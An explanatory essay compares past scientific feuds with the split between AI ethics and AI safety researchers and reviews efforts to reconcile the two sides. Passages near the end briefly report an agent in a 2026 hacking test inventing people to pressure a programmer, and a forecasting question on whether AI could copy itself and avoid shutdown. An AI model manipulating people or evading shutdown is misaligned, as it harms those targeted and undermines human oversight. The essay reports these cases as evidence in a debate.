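Fisher's paper usually gets credit for reconciling the two sides, but the open fighting had stopped long before then. Shan dates the end to soon after Weldon's death in 1906. By 1910 the plant breeders Herman Nilsson-Ehle in Sweden and Edward East in the United States had tested the idea that many genes affect one trait. The German physician Wilhelm Weinberg had published mathematics similar to Fisher's, which Fisher didn't know about. Meanwhile Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York was turning Mendel's theory into modern genetics.

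The old camps didn't welcome the proof. Fisher first sent his paper to the Royal Society in London, whose two referees were Pearson and the Mendelian Reginald Punnett. In his 1916 report, Punnett did not recommend publication. Fisher withdrew the paper, and it came out two years later in Edinburgh, partly at his own expense. So the hostility ended mainly because one of the chief opponents died and people from outside the quarrel took up the subject, and the proof then removed the reason to resume it.

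The philosopher David Hull called the dozen or so years of dispute between Bateson and the biometricians an "inexplicable embarrassment". Nordmann disagrees. He argues that the two sides wanted incompatible kinds of research, Bateson into the causes of variation and the biometricians into the effects of selection, and that each was a reasonable way to continue Darwin's work. In his view, the two theories seem obviously compatible only in hindsight. But even if Nordmann is right about the methods, Yule had explained in 1902 how the theories could fit together, and few people on either side acted on his explanation.

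The AI dispute resembles the feud between the biometricians and the Mendelians more in its social side than in its content. Those two camps had their own journals and champions, and they distrusted would-be peacemakers. But they were explaining the same thing, and Fisher could test his answer against measurements of real families. AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly study different problems. The nearest thing to a unifying theory is Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, in which small harms add up until society collapses, but nobody has data that could confirm it the way the sibling measurements supported Fisher's answer.

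### The schools of biological classification

Biologists in the 1960s agreed that species descend from common ancestors but disagreed about how classifications should reflect this. Crocodiles, for example, look much more like lizards than like birds, but they share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards.

Three schools of taxonomists disagreed about how to classify species. Pheneticists grouped species by overall similarity, measured over as many traits as possible and preferably by computer, because they thought nobody could know evolutionary history well enough to use it. They would put crocodiles with lizards. Cladists, who followed the German entomologist Willi Hennig, counted only traits that had newly evolved in a group's common ancestor. They would put crocodiles with birds, because both have a four-chambered heart that lizards lack. They didn't count the scales and cold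 blood that crocodiles share with lizards, because the ancestors of birds had them too. Evolutionary taxonomists such as Ernst Mayr accepted that family tree, but thought birds had changed so much that they deserved a class of their own.

*Hennigian Phylogenetics*, a chapter written during the dispute, identifies a fourth school and describes two decades of the literature as a "battleground". It adds that the conflict was mainly about concepts and methods of classification and did not affect most other work in the field.

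The cladists won the fight over how to classify organisms, which Hull followed closely and described in *Science as a Process* (1988). They had a clear rule that a student could learn and a computer could apply. One of them, Gareth Nelson, edited the field's main journal, *Systematic Zoology*, in the 1970s. Cladists founded the Willi Hennig Society in 1980, started their own journal, *Cladistics*, a few years later, and attracted many of the best students. Hull thought that factions like these can be good for science because researchers look for mistakes much more thoroughly in their opponents' work than in their friends'.

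Hull's account is disputed. *Processed science* (Farris, 2018) called his book "heavily fictionalized" and accused him of routinely suppressing or altering information unfavourable to the pheneticists. James Farris was a leading cladist and published the paper in *Cladistics*, thirty years after the book came out, so he is hardly neutral. Hull wasn't a detached observer either, having been an associate editor of *Systematic Zoology*. The cladists' broad victory isn't in doubt, but it is still unclear how much of it came from better arguments and how much from better organisation.

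The cladists won, but they adopted the pheneticists' use of computers and their habit of turning traits into numbers. Disputes over method continued. Once DNA sequencing became cheap, most biologists moved to statistical methods for building evolutionary trees, and some cladists resisted. In a 2016 editorial, the journal *Cladistics* told researchers who preferred other methods to defend them on philosophical grounds, and many biologists mocked it on Twitter.

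AI ethics or AI safety could win as the cladists did, by recruiting more people. Safety has more money, its training programmes are growing fast, and in 2025 it overtook ethics in the number of papers at the big conferences. But the cladists took over their opponents' question of how to classify organisms, so that work continued. If safety researchers displaced ethics researchers, fewer people would investigate why a welfare office had cut off the wrong families, and safety researchers wouldn't take over that work. A win would be evidence of better recruiting, but little evidence that the winner's problems mattered more.

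### Sociobiology

In 1975 the Harvard zoologist Edward O. Wilson published *Sociobiology*, a survey of social behaviour from insects to apes. Nearly all the controversy came from the last chapter, which applied some of the book's conclusions to human behaviour, including altruism, the division of labour between the sexes, religion and war. *Defenders of the Truth* (2000), Wilson Quarterly's review of a book about the controversy, describes this chapter as essentially an addendum.

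That year a group of professors and students in Boston formed the Sociobiology Study Group to oppose Wilson. Its members included two of his Harvard colleagues, the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. The group published a letter in the *New York Review of Books* that linked theories like Wilson's to American sterilisation laws and the gas chambers of Nazi Germany. At a scientific meeting in 1978, protesters from the International Committee Against Racism held up signs condemning Wilson, and one of them poured water over his head. Gould, who was on the platform with him, condemned the attack.

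The controversy was partly about how much of human behaviour natural selection explains, and partly about the political effects of people believing that it explains a lot. Critics thought weak evidence for such a claim was worse than no evidence, because governments might act on it. The historian Jumonville argues that both sides' contributions show how political the controversy was.

The fullest history of the sociobiology dispute is *Defenders of the Truth*, by the sociologist Ullica Segerstråle. She finds much of the criticism of E. O. Wilson unfair, but she doesn't think it was purely political. She interprets the conflict as a long battle over what counts as good science, between people who took different scientific and moral convictions for granted. Elsewhere she considers whether some participants were doing "science by political means". Wilson's critics thought a scientist had a duty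 to consider how others might misuse a claim before making it, while his defenders thought the duty was to find out whether it was true.

The critics probably made the field both more nervous and more careful. Many scientists who worked on these questions dropped the name "sociobiology" and called themselves behavioural ecologists or, if they studied people, evolutionary psychologists. In 1979, Gould and Lewontin published a famous paper that attacked the habit of assuming that every trait must be useful for something. Biologists of all kinds still cite it as a warning against inventing explanations without testing them.

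The dispute then faded without a settlement. In *Veritable origins or specious?*, Turney (2000) thought it looked set to "run and run". In a review of *Defenders of the Truth*, Harris (2001) described its history as "birth, death, transformation and rebirth". The study of animal social behaviour flourished, and the argument over human beings moved to new subjects under new names. Gould died in 2002, and Lewontin and Wilson in 2021.

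The dispute over Wilson's ideas continued after his death. Soon afterward, historians reported letters in which he had privately supported J. Philippe Rushton, a psychologist notorious for claims about race and intelligence. Some critics felt the letters proved them right about his motives. In 2025, a defender of Wilson complained in Quillette that the critics had condemned the supposed consequences of his ideas without weighing the evidence for them.

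The sociobiology dispute shares several arguments with the AI one. Wilson's critics traced his ideas back to eugenics, as Gebru and Torres do with the TESCREAL beliefs, and in both cases the ancestry was weaker evidence against the ideas than the critics hoped. In both disputes, one side thinks the other is lending scientific respectability to people with power. The disputes differ mostly in money and time. No company worth hundreds of billions of dollars depended for its value on Wilson being right, and no law depended on whether sociobiology was true, so the participants could let the argument continue into their old age.

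### Nature for its own sake or for people

The closest match to the AI dispute is an argument among conservation biologists that began around 2012. Peter Kareiva, then chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, a rich American charity, argued with several colleagues that conservationists should stop trying to fence nature off from people. He and his colleagues wanted them to work with companies and to protect nature mainly because it gives people clean water, food and protection from storms. Michael Soulé, one of the founders of conservation biology, replied that this "new conservation" would abandon species that were of no use to anyone. E. O. Wilson sided with Soulé.

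As in AI, the two sides shared many goals but distrusted each other's reasons. Money added to the distrust, because The Nature Conservancy had agreed in 2011 to take $10 million from the Dow Chemical Company's foundation for a joint project. The defenders of wild nature suspected the reformers of telling businesses what they wanted to hear, while the reformers suspected that the defenders cared more about tigers than about nearby villagers.

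In *A call for inclusive conservation*, published in *Nature* with 238 co-signatories, Tallis and Lubchenco (2014) asked conservationists to stop fighting among themselves, claiming that the infighting was stalling progress in protecting the planet. They proposed an ethic that accepts every reason for protecting nature, from its value in itself to its usefulness, and an equal role for women and for people of diverse ethnicities and cultures in deciding the field's future. Heather Tallis was lead scientist at The Nature Conservancy, a leading organization on one side of the dispute.

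A plea to accept every value can't resolve a real conflict, such as whether a government should move a village out of a national park. But people with different values often support the same action. A forest that supplies a city's water may also contain rare frogs, and people who care only about the water can vote for the same reserve as people who care only about the frogs.

### Whether conservationists really formed two camps

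Five years after the appeal, *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook, Fisher and Holmes, 2019) reported a survey of 9,264 ordinary conservationists in 149 countries. The paper described the public debate as polarised, acrimonious and dominated by a group that didn't represent the profession.

The answers varied along three independent dimensions. The first was support for conservation that benefits and consults local people, and the second was support for a science-led approach that protects nature for its own sake. Both had wide support, which suggests they are not rival camps. The third, support for conservation through capitalism, was the contentious one, but even there Sandbrook and colleagues found a spread of opinion and no distinct clusters.

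Cambridge Conservation Initiative's *Conservationists share ‘core aims’ but clash over ways forward, study finds* gives some of the figures.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Corporations can be a positive force for conservation | 84% |
| Economic reasons risk displacing other motives for protecting species | 73% |
| The movement needs the support of corporations | 62% |
| Economic arguments for conservation are risky | 61% |
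| Conservation should work with capitalism | 52% |

If 84% of conservationists think corporations can help and 73% worry that economic reasons for conservation will crowd out others, at least 57% must hold both views, a combination that neither Kareiva nor Soulé was known for defending.

Large disagreements remained. The University of Cambridge reported that conservationists agreed on aims such as maintaining ecosystems and reducing the environmental impact of the world's richest people, but were deeply split on whether to put an economic value on nature. They also disagreed about the need for protected areas, moving people to create them, and the worth of non-native species. Women and people from Africa and South America leaned towards conservation that benefits communities, while men and North Americans leaned towards the science-led approach, according to the University of Leeds' *Conservationists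 share core aims, but major rifts remain* (2019). A later paper by the same team, Luque-Lora, Keane and colleagues' *A global analysis of factors predicting conservationists' values* (2022), examined how those values vary with education, profession and home country.

People chose whether to take part in the survey, and the sample was skewed towards Europe and North America. People with no strong feelings about the feud may also have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire than those who were tired of it. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how much people in the field disliked each other or whether the 2014 appeal had calmed anyone down.

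Still, governments eventually found room for both sides' goals without having to agree on why nature matters. The global biodiversity agreement of December 2022 aims to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. It also contains commitments on the rights of indigenous peoples and on nature's benefits to people.

Nobody has run a survey like Sandbrook's on AI ethics and AI safety researchers. The closest is Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, which found two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Yet 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample was small and Field wasn't comparing the two communities, but the clusters are a reason not to assume that AI researchers' views are as mixed as conservationists' turned out to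 be.

Conservationists agreed that species were dying out but argued about why it mattered and what to do about it. AI researchers argue about values and funders too, but they also disagree on whether one of the main dangers exists. If conservationists had disagreed about whether any animal was at risk of extinction, a call to respect everyone's values would probably have achieved less.

### How the four feuds compare

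| Feud | Main disagreement | What ended or eased it | What it shares with the AI dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity | Facts and methods | Weldon's death, new researchers, then Fisher's proof | Separate journals, ignored peacemakers |
| Classification | Methods, and what a classification is for | Cladists took over the field | A race for recruits |
| Sociobiology | Facts mixed with politics | Participants aged, and researchers changed the subject's name | Charges of eugenics and of serving the powerful |
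| Conservation | Values, money and advocacy | Overlapping aims, and policies that serve both | Distrust of corporate funding, and many shared policies |

The feuds ended most completely when the two sides were answering the same question. Fisher showed that both sides were right about heredity, and the cladists offered a better way to build family trees. Research could not settle the conservation feud in this way, because no experiment can show whether a frog has value in itself. The sociobiology feud involved both kinds of question. Biologists largely settled the questions about ants and birds with more research, but people still argue about the political use of claims about human nature.

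If the AI dispute follows the same pattern, evidence can settle the questions about what AI systems can do and how they behave, as it has partly done since 2023, but the two sides will still disagree about how to weigh a possible extinction against an actual injustice. The realistic hope is that people on both sides will support some of the same laws.

### Feuds that don't fit

Several other disputes remain unresolved even though they are largely about facts. Decades of data on dietary salt have produced neither a unifying result nor a winner that both sides recognise. Doctors still disagree about persistent Lyme disease after controlled trials, and neuroscientists still disagree about consciousness after experiments designed to settle the question. Factual questions can stay open for a very long time, especially if the effects are small or each side distrusts the other's studies.

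Disputes over values can also end with one side discredited. In the early twentieth century many geneticists, including Fisher, supported eugenics, and others opposed it. After the crimes of the Nazis, eugenics lost nearly all its respectability, and few people today would regret that its opponents refused to compromise. Some critics of TESCREAL probably see their own dispute the same way, and an appeal for mutual respect will sound to them like a request to tolerate something shameful.

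Statistics is a different exception. For most of the twentieth century, statisticians fought over whether a probability is a long-run frequency or, as the Bayesians said, a degree of belief. Nobody refuted either view, but in the 1990s computers became fast enough to make Bayesian methods practical, and many statisticians now use whichever approach suits the problem. This dispute over foundations and methods ended in coexistence because better tools made the argument less important. The climate campaigners' objection to adaptation also weakened because circumstances changed, without either side winning the argument.

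### The trouble with hindsight

Disputes over facts are also easier to distinguish from disputes over values after they have ended. In 1904 Bateson and Pearson disagreed about what biology should be, and their contemporaries could reasonably have called that a dispute over values. It looks factual now because Fisher found a fact that resolved it. If people call a dispute "factual" only when facts have ended it, the rule that facts end factual disputes is true by definition and useless for prediction.

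Participants also wrote much of the history. Shan notes that 1970s histories of the fight over Mendel closely echo the memoirs of Punnett, who sided with Bateson and remembered the 1904 meeting as a complete victory for him, though whether the historians relied on Punnett needs more careful study. Shan also thinks the two-camp story hides how varied opinions were, since Yule, Darbishire and Weldon all ended up somewhere between the camps, and important work on heredity was going on in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Future historians of AI may likewise find that a story of two camps, "ethics" and "safety", hides a wider range of opinions and work.

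These four feuds may also be unrepresentative, because historians write about dramatic feuds and readers remember those with a clear ending. Disputes that people lost interest in, or that drove one side out of research, are less well recorded. A better test would start with disputes identified from records made at the time, such as the debate pages of scientific journals in 1980. Researchers could classify each dispute as mainly about facts or mainly about values before looking up how it ended. Nobody seems to have done this, so it is only a reasonable guess that the pattern in these four feuds holds more generally.

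These feuds were slow to end. Fisher's paper appeared 24 years after Weldon and Bateson began arguing in print, and the cladists needed about as long to win. Sociobiology outlived its main opponents. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and legislators are writing the rules for it now. If that forecast is even roughly right, AI researchers can't rely on retirements and a new generation to end their dispute. The conservationists' case suggests that agreement on particular policies comes faster, since the 2022 agreement came ten years after their feud began.

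## Ways of getting opponents to work together, and how they have fared on AI

Researchers have tried to work with their opponents by running joint studies, signing joint lists of measures, sharing conferences and working on the same problems. On AI, the lists have gone better than the studies, probably because people can sign a list without giving up any of their beliefs.

### How an adversarial collaboration works

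In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did most to promote the method. He disliked the usual exchange, in which one side publishes a criticism, the other publishes a reply and nobody runs a new experiment. A typical collaboration has five steps:

1. The opponents find a question on which they expect different results, and write down their predictions.
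2. They choose an arbiter whom both sides trust.
3. They agree on the procedure and on what each possible result would mean, and register the plan publicly before collecting any data.
4. The arbiter or other neutral researchers collect and analyse the data.
5. Everyone publishes the results together, whichever side they favour. Opponents who still disagree about what the results mean each write their own interpretation.

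The third step matters most, because people are good at explaining away a result once they have seen it. Kahneman joked that adversaries gained 15 IQ points when they faced an unwelcome result.

### Three collaborations in psychology

In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez repeatedly got conflicting results in experiments on motivation at work. Latham found that people did about as well with assigned goals as with goals they had helped to set, while Erez found that they did worse with assigned goals. Edwin Locke, a leading researcher on goals, acted as arbiter, and the three searched for differences in procedure between the two sets of experiments.

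They then ran four joint experiments, which they published in 1988 as *Resolving scientific disputes by the joint design of crucial experiments by the antagonists*. The main cause of their conflicting results was that Latham's experimenters gave a reason for the goal they assigned, while Erez's simply announced it. People did about as well with an assigned goal that came with a reason as with one they had helped to set, so both researchers had reported their own experiments correctly.

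Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman had a less clear result in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* (2001). Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a fictional woman called Linda, who was bright, outspoken and concerned about discrimination, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

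People who read a description of a woman often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is logically impossible. Hertwig thought people would stop making this mistake if researchers asked how many of 100 such women were bank tellers, and avoided an ambiguity in the word "and". Kahneman expected them to keep making it. In their joint experiments, with Mellers as arbiter, people made the mistake with some versions of the question and not with others. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on the data, but each wrote his own interpretation.

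In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with 6,181 people in total. They asked whether conservatives, people at both political extremes, or no group in particular are slowest to change their beliefs when the evidence changes, and concluded in their subtitle that "The answer depends on the question".

### What the adversaries say afterwards

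For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark wrote to 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations and heard back from 29, who had worked on 13 of them. Ten said someone's beliefs had changed, seven said nobody's had, and twelve said it was complicated. None of the 29 said the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their beliefs enough.

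Most of the researchers still thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 would do it again, although nine of those were hesitant. They found it harder than an ordinary project, mainly because the two sides had to argue about every choice of method. They advised choosing an opponent who was willing to learn, involving junior colleagues with less to defend, and writing everything down. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which group of participants was which, so that she couldn't favour either side.

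These answers are too favorable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. People who suspect that their theory is wrong may also be the least willing to take part. When a theory's main defenders refuse, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people who work with them.

### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and in people that network is probably at the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely in a burst of activity called ignition, a process that requires the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

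Supporters of both theories designed the test with neutral researchers. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reported the results. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, in 120 people, with MEG, which detects magnetic fields, in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients.

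Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. They tuned their methods on a third of the fMRI and MEG data and ran the registered analyses on the rest.

| Question | IIT: prediction and result | GNWT: prediction and result |
|---|---|---|
| Which brain areas contain information about what a person sees? | Mainly the back. Electrodes there told faces from objects with over 95% accuracy. | The prefrontal cortex as well. Accuracy there was about 70%, but it held no information about which face or object it was. |
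| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | The back of the brain represents it throughout. This was true of the kind of image but not of its orientation. | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and when it vanishes. It did so only at the start. |
| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, throughout. They did so only briefly. | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly. The registered measure showed no link in the electrode data, but another measure did. |

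The biggest problem for GNWT was the missing burst of activity at the end, and the biggest problem for IIT was the lack of sustained coordination at the back of the brain. Both sides could still defend their theories. Only 12 of the electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for IIT, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The experiment also tested where consciousness happens in the brain, so a theorist could propose a different location and keep the theory's mathematics. Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner, and they printed each side's interpretation alongside their own.

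Critics have three complaints about the method. First, according to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, these projects take years and millions of dollars, test only a few theories at a time and may not eliminate any. Consciousness research has more than two dozen theories, and testing every pair among just 24 of them would take 276 projects. Second, according to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, opponents may compromise on an experiment that every theory can make a prediction about, even if that prediction isn't central to the theory. Third, registration didn't stop the argument about what the results meant, since GNWT's supporters have published their own reading of the data, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes.

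But the opponents are still working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test in monkeys and mice by a team that includes prominent supporters of both theories.

### The letter that called a theory pseudoscience

The consortium announced its first results in June 2023, and news reports described integrated information theory as a leading theory. That September, 124 scholars signed a public letter calling it "pseudoscience". Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter, told Scientific American, in *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, that the theory got more attention than its scientific merit justified. He hoped the letter would reach young researchers, journal editors and funders. The letter was boundary work, an effort by researchers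 to decide who counts as doing legitimate science.

Liad Mudrik, who co-led the test, replied that her team had tested the theory and even falsified one of its predictions. Anil Seth, who doesn't support IIT, called the label "pseudoscience" inflammatory. The philosopher David Chalmers, who had also worked on the test, compared it to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", ScienceAlert reported.

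The letter shows that a careful collaboration between two camps can anger researchers outside it, because the test publicizes the chosen theories. A contest between one champion of AI safety and one of AI ethics would carry the same risk. It would also encourage people to think that everyone belongs to one camp or the other.

### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

The most thorough adversarial collaboration on AI concerned the chance of an existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The worried group were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

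The two groups read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The table uses the median figures from the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
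| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither group changed its forecasts much, and many of the people who did change theirs didn't credit the other side's arguments. Misunderstanding explains little of this, because both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

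Different expectations about the near future also explain little of the disagreement. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether evaluators at METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to one of their top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair.

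The groups differed most in their general picture of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals after humans reached their continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

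A commenter on the institute's post suggested another reason for that last difference, which is that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory because the historical record favours the sceptics. Another commenter thought that an argument that fails to persuade skilled forecasters probably isn't good enough. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles whether the worried group was wrong.

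### Why the same evidence can widen the gap

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, helps to explain why the forecasters' cruxes did so little. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. If some new evidence is $L$ times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, then

$$\text{odds after} = L \times \text{odds before}$$

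A sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% would reach the worried group's 20% only after seeing evidence about 200 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Weaker evidence would leave the sceptic below 20%, even if both sides agreed completely about what it meant.

| Evidence | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points |
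| Ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 1.2% | 71% | 70 points |
| Ten times as likely if it isn't | 0.01% | 2.4% | 2.4 points |

Alarming evidence would widen the gap in percentage points between the sceptic and the worried person, even though it would make the sceptic ten times more worried. Reassuring evidence would narrow the gap, mostly because the worried person's estimate has much further to fall. So two people can share all their evidence, interpret it honestly and in the same way, and still disagree widely for years.

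### What the forecasting project leaves open

This project tested people with different forecasts, so it shows less about the rivalry between AI safety and AI ethics. Most of the sceptics were general forecasters with no particular commitment to studying present harms. The project was also small, and the effective altruists who helped recruit the worried group may have chosen people more committed than the average AI researcher.

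Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but it is only weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

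In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test of July 2026, an agent invented people to pressure a programmer. This was close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. Asking the original 22 people for new forecasts would be an easy way to find out whether it changed their minds.

### The joint list of November 2025

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* make different forecasts, but the two teams wrote a joint article in Asterisk listing statements that both could accept, rather than arguing over a single probability. They got round their biggest disagreement with two conditional statements that each team could accept without changing its forecast. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future.

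They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that models would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, and that spreading AI through the economy is generally good. They thought governments need the staff and knowledge to follow what AI companies are doing. Both teams also supported safeguards such as independent audits.

The list is the best example of agreement between people who had been publicly arguing about AI, but it leaves out parts of the quarrel, such as discrimination and working conditions. Narayanan had also given up the distraction argument well before he helped write the list, so he was easier to reach agreement with than many ethics researchers would be.

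### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases in which people accept a rule but not each other's reasons for it. One of his examples is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its members couldn't agree whether the purpose of punishment was to deter crime or to give criminals what they deserved, so they set the question aside and based the guidelines largely on the average sentences that judges had passed before.

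Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), two years before the pause letter. They proposed that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns cooperate on selected policies that suit both, while keeping their own views about why the policies matter. Coalitions like the one behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration work in much the same way.

Groups that support the same rule for different reasons may disagree when someone has to interpret it. Suppose both communities support a law requiring independent audits of AI systems. An ethics researcher will want auditors to measure how often the system fails each group of people, and a safety researcher will want them to check whether it deceives its testers. If the law doesn't say which, the two sides will have the argument they avoided during drafting when a regulator writes the auditors' instructions,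 and companies will argue for the cheaper option. Advocates could reduce this risk by agreeing on a list of required tests before the law passes, even if they never agree on which tests matter most.

### Shared conferences

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by the safety researcher Stuart Russell, tries to serve both communities. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the AI summit there. Its July 2026 proceedings included the study of the split by Roytburg and Miller, who told members that the split was their "defining challenge and opportunity".

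A shared conference helps people meet but doesn't make them work together. Safety and ethics researchers have published at the big machine-learning conferences for years while mostly ignoring each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe shared events where the organisers run parallel sessions with no contact between them, or where each side states its priorities on a panel and nobody asks a difficult question.

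IASEAI could find out whether it does better by counting its papers with authors from both communities and checking whether those authors had worked together before. Part of its funding comes from the Future of Life Institute, which may put off some of the people IASEAI most needs.

### What went into the Singapore Consensus

In May 2026 the Singapore government brought researchers, officials and companies together to agree on what AI safety research should do next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that July, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The agreement therefore crosses national and commercial rivalries.

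It is less impressive as an agreement between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. The three lead writers all work mainly on safety. Seven contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, including Max Tegmark, who sits on the steering committee. The ethics side includes a few well-known people, such as Rumman Chowdhury, who used to run Twitter's ethics team, and two people from the Partnership on AI. Nobody on the contributor list is from the AI Now Institute or DAIR. The list doesn't show who wrote which part, so outsiders can't tell how much influence the ethics contributors had.

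The priorities are a better guide, and several of them concern present harms. One covers sexual images of children and "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. Another covers chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs, and recommends releasing such products gradually, as doctors do with new drugs. But the executive summary calls three priorities critical: the misuse of AI, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight. Discrimination and working conditions aren't among them.

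The contributors also accept one of the ethics community's main arguments. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless companies have stronger incentives to use them. On sexual images of children, they consider the science fairly mature and think the obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. A research agenda can't do much about that, which is why ethics researchers tend to ask for enforcement.

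### Working on the same problem

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think it may be neither possible nor desirable to unite the two communities or their philosophies. They propose "critical bridging", in which researchers from both sides work on particular research problems together and are open about what they can't agree on. This could mean a workshop where opponents criticize each other's methods, a joint attempt to break a system, or an evaluation that both communities design.

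The two fields already engage with each other most often over human values. About 31% of the papers that bridge the fields deal with moral reasoning, as do 31% of those that confront the other field, compared with 10% of those that ignore it. The bridging papers often use a safety method to answer an ethics question. For example, a technique for training a model on people's preferences raises the question of whose preferences to use. The confrontational papers are about whether anyone can combine conflicting preferences into one target.

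Safety researchers trace the circuits inside language models to find out how they reach an answer. Ethics researchers have rarely used this method. The two groups could also use it together to find out why a model gives lower scores to job applicants from one group. Ethics researchers would get an explanation that a rejected applicant's lawyer might use, and safety researchers could test the method on a known fault.

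An ethics researcher and a safety researcher working on a shared problem would both have a reason to finish the project, even if each thought the other's worries were silly. However, there is little evidence that this kind of bridging works. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show that shared problems exist, but they did not test whether papers bridging the fields led to better research or better relations.

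### The case against bridging

Bridging can create a false impression of agreement. The Singapore contributors were encouraged by "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities", but those experts had accepted an invitation to discuss AI safety, and ethics researchers who thought the whole agenda misguided were unlikely to be among them. A minister who reads the word "consensus" may conclude that nobody serious disagrees. Publishing the disagreements alongside the agreements would help. The neuroscientists did something similar when they printed three interpretations of the same data.

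Companies and researchers can also adopt the other side's language and change nothing else, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call superficial co-optation. A laboratory might add a paragraph on fairness to a safety report and continue as before. The danger is greater for ethics researchers, because the safety community has far more money and is growing faster. The difference in funding also makes a merger on equal terms hard to arrange. Some critics may be suspicious of the proposal because Kasirzadeh works at Google DeepMind as well as at Carnegie Mellon University.

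The third objection is that a bridging project gives people reasons to be polite, which makes them poorer critics of each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation can be useful, because it exposes whose evidence counts and how money affects a field. They also accept that separate communities may explore more ideas than a united one.

But critics don't have to work separately from the people they criticise. Summerfield's team criticised research on AI scheming from inside a government institute that does such research. Adversarial collaboration also depends on people continuing to disagree. Participants state their criticisms before the results come in, when it is harder to tailor them to the findings.

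These objections apply most strongly to joint statements and merged institutions, and much less to a single experiment, which leaves both sides free to attack each other afterward.

### Which method suits which disagreement

| Kind of disagreement | Most suitable method | What it won't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about today's systems | Adversarial collaboration | What the result means for future systems |
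| Facts about the distant future | Recorded forecasts on nearer questions | Most of the gap |
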